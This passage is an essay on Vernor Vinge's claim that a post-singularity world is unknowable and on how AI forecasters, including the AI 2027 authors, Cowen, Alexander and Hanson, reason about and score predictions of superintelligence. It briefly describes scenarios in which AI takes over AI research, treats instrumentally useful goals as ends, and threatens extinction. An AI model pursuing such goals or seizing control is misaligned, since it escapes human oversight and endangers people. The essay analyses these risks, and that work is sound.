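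Another contributor, Michael Lorrey, questioned whether we would still be the goldfish by then. If people became more intelligent on the way, they would see further, and the singularity would recede like a horizon. Vinge accepted that somebody who became greater than human would see it more as a horizon, but he doubted that this would still be the same person in any useful sense. He wrote that one could call a child an enhanced embryo, but the change is so large that "horizon" seems the wrong word for it. Vinge's reply doesn't help people who want to make forecasts now, since they have only their present minds.

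Vinge also kept describing the world after a singularity, though he said nobody could describe it. He attached to his replies a short 1996 essay in which minds merge and separate as easily as companies do, and the losers in a competition go on to take part in whatever comes next. He recalled saying, or having a character say, that any goal a human could state and objectively measure might be attainable after a singularity. He accepted some exceptions based on the physical limits Nielsen raised. Making that claim and then correcting it required knowing at least a little about what follows a singularity.

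In later interviews, Vinge returned to the stronger language. He told Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the world afterwards would be "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity". In 2008, according to Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said only that the future could become difficult for us to comprehend. In 2011 he told another interviewer, Ottinger, that the consequences were "essentially unknowable". He did not answer Hanson in any of these remarks. The mild claim he defended in 1998 is still much easier to believe, and it allows for a good deal of forecasting.

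## Unpredictability as a stance in forecasting

By 1998 Vinge was defending only a mild version of his claim, that people could know less about a superhuman world than about any earlier future. If he was right, forecasters should be less confident in their predictions than usual. They still have to decide whether to give probabilities, write scenarios or decline to forecast.

### What the claim is good for

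The claim is a useful warning against detailed stories. Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true, though often more convincing. A scenario with ten steps, each 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened, has an 11% chance of happening in full.

People who write scenarios know that the future is hard to predict. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story, with dates, in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The AI in the story comes to treat things that are useful for many different goals as ends in themselves. Eli Lifland, a co-author, gave that detail a chance of perhaps 10% or 20% in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said an AI's exact goal is so hard to predict that any single guess is unlikely to be right.

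The claim also favours plans that work in many different futures. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in November 2026 that a plan is bad if it would fail when superintelligence arrives in 2027, and equally bad if it would fail when superintelligence takes longer. The table gives invented scores out of ten for three plans.

| Plan | Superintelligence in 2027 | Superintelligence later |
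|---|---|---|
| Assume 2027 | 10 | 0 |
| Assume later | 0 | 10 |
| Prepare for both | 7 | 7 |

If the chance of 2027 is *p*, the first plan is worth 10*p* on average, the second 10(1 − *p*) and the third always 7. Preparing for both is best whenever *p* is between 30% and 70%, so people who put the chance at 40% and 60% can agree on what to do. But if the chance were only 5%, the second plan, which assumes a later date, would be best, with an average worth of 9.5. Someone who refused to give even a rough probability couldn't tell which plan was best.

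Forecasters' categories may not last either. Alexander Chislenko, who also commented on Vinge's idea in 1998, noticed that forecasters kept changing what they measured. They plotted population until its growth slowed, then energy use, then expansion into space, and then computer memory and speed. He thought people naturally watch whatever is about to peak and see all of history as preparation for it. He recalled calculating with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

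The *AI 2027* team has had trouble forecasting with METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete. The team had used it to forecast when AI companies would rather lose their human programmers than their AI ones. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that nobody knew what time horizon this would require, or whether any finite one would be enough. They also began to use company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

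### The complaint that it ends inquiry

Anders Sandberg complained in the 1990s that many discussions of the singularity ended with the claim that nobody can predict anything about the world after it. He compared this to religious believers ending an argument with "It is the Will of God". He also thought this claim made people feel helpless, because they came to see the singularity as all-powerful and inevitable.

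In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Robin Hanson wrote that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for many intelligent people who cared about the future. He added that some of Vinge's fans rebuked anyone who tried to analyse what might come after the singularity, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans instead.

Nick Bostrom agreed about the mental block and added a practical objection. People convinced they could know nothing about the world after a singularity would have no reason to try to make it go well, because they could not predict the effects of their actions now.

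This objection shows what people give up by accepting the strong claim, but not that the claim is false. But even very little knowledge is enough to avoid the objection. If one policy gave a 52% chance of a good outcome and another gave 50%, the difference would be worth a great deal of effort when the whole human future is at stake.

Even if people knew nothing about the world after a singularity, they would still have one decision to make, which is whether to enter it yet. They know something about the world they live in, so they can ask whether to exchange it for one they know nothing about.

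### Cowen and Alexander on radical uncertainty

The economist Tyler Cowen thought this choice did not really exist. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), he argued that nearly all living Americans had spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", with their country dominant and no radical change in technology. He thought AI was about to end at least the second condition. He expected it to panic many people, disorient the rest, and do a lot of harm but considerably more good.

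He wrote that nobody at the start of the printing press or of fossil fuels had much idea what they would lead to, and that people are still bad at predicting the medium-term and long-term effects of such technologies. He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is pretty unlikely. He saw human extinction through AI as one distant possibility among many.

Cowen also argued that thoughtful people became so worried because they reasoned about the future from a blank slate. In his view, destroying things is easier than creating them, and a story about destruction is easier to tell than one about how a changed society would hold together, so people grow more pessimistic the longer they reason this way. He still supported research on making AI do what people intend, and had funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

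He imagined a reader asking whether anyone would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He answered that there was no "ongoing stasis" to choose instead. He concluded that "we should take the plunge" because the quiet period was ending anyway and people might as well benefit from the change, including through help with other dangers and a longer American lead over China.

Cowen's essay first appeared on the blog Marginal Revolution (MR). Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied on Astral Codex Ten with *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 33%, so he thought things would probably turn out all right, but he denied that uncertainty was a reason to think so.

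Alexander considered three stronger versions of Cowen's argument. One is that inventions have almost never threatened humanity, so we should assume the risk is very low unless strong evidence shows otherwise. He asked readers to imagine astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. There are no previous cases from which to calculate a rate. For AI, one person could count the hundred or so major inventions since farming, none of which killed everyone, while another could count the dozen or so times a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor and get a rate near 100%. Each would have to justify their choice of comparison.

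Another version of this argument treats extinction as just one of many possible outcomes, but those outcomes need not be equally likely or equally detailed. The aliens might be scientists or missionaries, or might want to buy uranium. If we list 99 harmless endings and one fatal one, the ship seems to have only a 1% chance of killing us, and we could make it seem even safer by inventing more harmless endings.

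The last version is that an unproven danger should count as zero. Alexander compared this to early assurances that there was no evidence the new coronavirus could spread between people, when there was also no evidence that it couldn't.

He is right about all three, but he doesn't quote Cowen's passage about stasis, on which the advice to take the plunge partly depends. Cowen said that staying put was impossible and that the gains would probably exceed the losses, not that AI would be fine because nobody could predict it.

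If nobody can predict even the medium-term effects of AI, as Cowen argues, then he cannot know that the good will considerably outweigh the bad. The end of stasis also doesn't settle how fast AI development should go. And his historical examples are a biased sample, because they can include only inventions that humanity survived.

A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* further objected that doubt about the long-term effects of AI does not answer a technical argument about what a particular system might do soon after somebody switches it on. Engineers can tell that a particular design of nuclear power station might melt down without knowing how nuclear power will change society over a century. The reader also disagreed with people who thought disaster almost inevitable.

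Cowen's statement that every specific scenario is unlikely can be true even if the overall chance of extinction is high. Suppose there are 100 equally likely scenarios and 33 of them end in extinction. Each scenario has a 1% chance, but extinction has a 33% chance.

Alexander's own rule for total ignorance, which gives any statement a probability of 50%, isn't much safer. Nobody can give 50% each to "people flourish", "people survive but live badly" and "people die out", because the three would add up to 150%. Dividing the probability equally makes the answer depend on how the outcomes are listed. With these three, extinction gets 33%, but splitting the good outcome into eight kinds of flourishing would cut that to 10%.

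Pessimists can make the same mistake, because not knowing what a superintelligence would do is no more a reason to expect disaster than to expect success. It would be wrong to conclude that a superintelligence will almost certainly kill us just because very few of its countless possible goals leave room for people. That reasoning treats every goal as equally likely, but companies train AI systems in particular ways that make some goals more likely than others. Both sides need evidence about how AI systems behave and how people are likely to control them.

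### What forecasters gain by giving a number

Alexander complained that Cowen never said what probability he meant by "distant". A number lets other people check a forecast. The usual check is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For *N* forecasts it is

*B* = (1/*N*) Σ (*f* − *o*)²

where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

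Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens, because the error is always one half and the score is the error squared. If 70% of a large set of events happen, a forecaster who gives each one a 70% chance scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 on average.

| Probability given each time | Average score when 70% of the events happen |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.25 |
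| 100% | 0.30 |

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 90% will on average score no better than one who says 50%, so overconfidence can cancel out everything a forecaster knows. This supports the event-horizon claim as a warning against overconfidence, but a forecaster who says 70% will still score better on average than one who says 50%. People who refuse to forecast get no score, so nobody can correct them and they can't find out whether they tend to expect too much or too little.

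Scores are little help in judging forecasts of extinction, because they can be worked out only if humanity survives, and in that case they always favor the optimist. Alexander's 33% will score about 0.11, while somebody who said 1% will get a better score of 0.0001.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that these probabilities make vague fears look falsely precise. They first published the essay in 2024 and reissued it in October 2026 because they thought the newer estimates were no more rigorous. They generally favour putting numbers on forecasts, and Narayanan advises a large expert panel that does so. But they object that estimates of extinction risk, unlike almost every other number policymakers receive, don't come from a validated method, and that a democratic government has to be able to justify costly policies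 to people who reasonably disagree.

They are right that 33% is a guess. But a government that does nothing is also guessing, because it assumes the risk is small enough to ignore, and it should have to defend that assumption too.

Forecasters' record on more ordinary questions is good, though it mostly covers short periods. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters, the people with the best records, predicted which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead.

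AI systems are now about as good. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest to predict events over the following months, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Nobody yet knows how far this skill extends. Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Anyone who wants to steer events needs answers to such questions. Knowing the chance of a catastrophe would help a government little if it could not also estimate how much a given law would reduce it.

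### Hanson's world of copied minds

Hanson followed his own advice in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. He supposed that people would learn to scan a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer, and would do so before building human-level AI by other means. He called such a copy an "em", short for emulation. He then asked what standard results in economics, physics, computer science and other fields implied about a world full of ems.

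Hanson's reasoning about wages shows the method. Suppose it costs $2 an hour to run one more em, and the em can earn $40. Competing computer owners would profit from each new copy, so they would keep making copies until the extra workers drove the wage down to little more than $2. Hanson concluded that ems would earn barely enough to cover their running costs. Most would be copies of a few hundred very productive people, living in a few dense cities, and the economy might double every month or so. He expected the whole era to last only a year or two by ordinary clocks, and mostly declined to say what would follow.

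The argument about wages depends only on cheap copying and open competition, so it would apply equally to other AI that could do the same jobs. Hanson's many predictions about how ems would live, love and organise themselves also depend on the assumption that an em thinks and feels like the person it came from. Critics doubted that this would last, since people who could copy minds might soon learn to edit them. The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, argued that people would choose to copy the most docile workers, so the independent society Hanson described would not emerge.

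The starting assumption now looks doubtful too. When Hanson wrote the book, he thought that at past rates of progress, other routes to human-level AI could take centuries. Companies have since built very capable systems by training them on data, and nobody has emulated a human brain.

This doesn't refute the book, because Hanson was describing what would happen *if* ems came first, but nobody may ever be able to check most of his predictions. He showed that a careful person can say a great deal about a world after human-level machines, contrary to the claim that nothing can be said, though this doesn't establish that he was right about that world.

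### AI 2027 and its grades

*AI 2027* is much easier to check. Its writers worked through the story period by period until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. They published two endings, one in which companies race ahead and one in which they slow down, and said they aimed to predict accurately. They later added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. These statements are consistent because a forecast with a long tail can peak in one year and still have more than half of its probability in later years.

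*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) compared the first nine months of the AI 2027 scenario with what happened. The project is the scenario authors' own organisation, so they were assessing their own predictions.

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Annual revenue of $18 billion for the leading company | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
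| A company worth $500 billion by June | OpenAI, in October |
| The leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months ahead |
| AI agents that impress people but remain unreliable | Broadly correct |

Overall, they judged that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most predictions without numbers were on schedule. At that pace, an event the scenario placed 21 months after publication would happen about 32 months after it. The takeoff would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and they thought slower growth in computing power and staff would delay it a little further.

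The grade depends on which forecast they compared with the outcome. METR's time horizon had advanced at almost exactly the pace of one typical path from their model, but at only two-thirds the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error. They also gave themselves a poor mark for how much AI was speeding up AI research. One of them explained in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the starting date.

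Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's forecasts moved later during 2025, then earlier again. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for automated programming forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The largest change came in November, after a report from METR.

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was making AI progress very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI. They would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3. Outsiders can't check this estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help competitors.

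Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If so, the speed-up was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, their own model's probability of a speed-up that large by November was under 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive. If METR is right, that forecast gets a Brier score above 0.92 on this question, close to the worst possible score of 1.

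They admitted the error and looked for its causes, which they could do because they had published a number. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this level of AI as the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.

Others thought they had overreacted. Mowshowitz put the chance of such a system in 2027 at a little below 50%, and thought much of the evidence had been available for months to anyone who believed what the companies said about themselves. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), OpenAI published richer data than Anthropic and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are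 Wrong* that the length of real tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* implied.

The February grades are more reliable than the November comparison because they cover many predictions, and anyone can look up OpenAI's revenue or a test score. The November comparison covers one quantity at one company, and relies on evidence that almost nobody outside Anthropic and METR has seen. But that quantity matters most to the story, since everything after 2026 depends on AI speeding up AI research.

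### How far apart the forecasts are

Forecasts of the next few milestones still differ a good deal, even among people who expect them soon, and some forecasters have moved their own dates by years. The table compares forecasts from before and after METR's report. Both of Lifland's medians come from one of his posts, which Mowshowitz quotes.

| Forecasters | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before the report | Superhuman AI researcher | Median of about 2030 |
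| Kokotajlo, before the report | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| Lifland, after the report | Superhuman AI researcher | Median of 2027 |
| Mowshowitz, after the report | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027, but not far under |
| Lifland and colleagues, after the report | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

Lifland's median moved by about three years, mostly because of a single report on one company. He may have been right to move it, but a date that can shift so far so quickly warrants only limited confidence. Mowshowitz would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody slowed down and nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028.

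Definitions explain part of the gap, since an AI that could take over AI research might still be unable to do many other jobs. One of the shortest forecasts is from Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study. The day after the report came out, she wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. Mother Jones reports a consensus, even among people who fear such extreme risks, that these risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. Critics doubt that a runaway explosion will happen at all, partly because recent progress came with huge increases in money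 and computing power that may not continue.

Forecasters' track records give some reason to prefer the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, because most of what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

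Forecasters erred in both directions, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey that asked people to predict a year of results. The AI Futures Project notes that respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, when the best was 81%, but predicted only about half of AI companies' combined revenue. People who underestimated progress over the last 18 months may still be right to expect a long wait for AGI, because the final step could be much harder than the ones that tests have measured so far.

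Vinge's claim explains almost none of this disagreement. He thought the future would become opaque once minds smarter than ours were making the decisions, but these forecasters disagree about when people will build such minds. Their difficulties are mostly ordinary ones, such as secret data, vague definitions and trends that may not continue. Unless companies deliberately slow down, both the *AI 2027* team's latest forecast and Mowshowitz's should be ready to score by the end of 2027.
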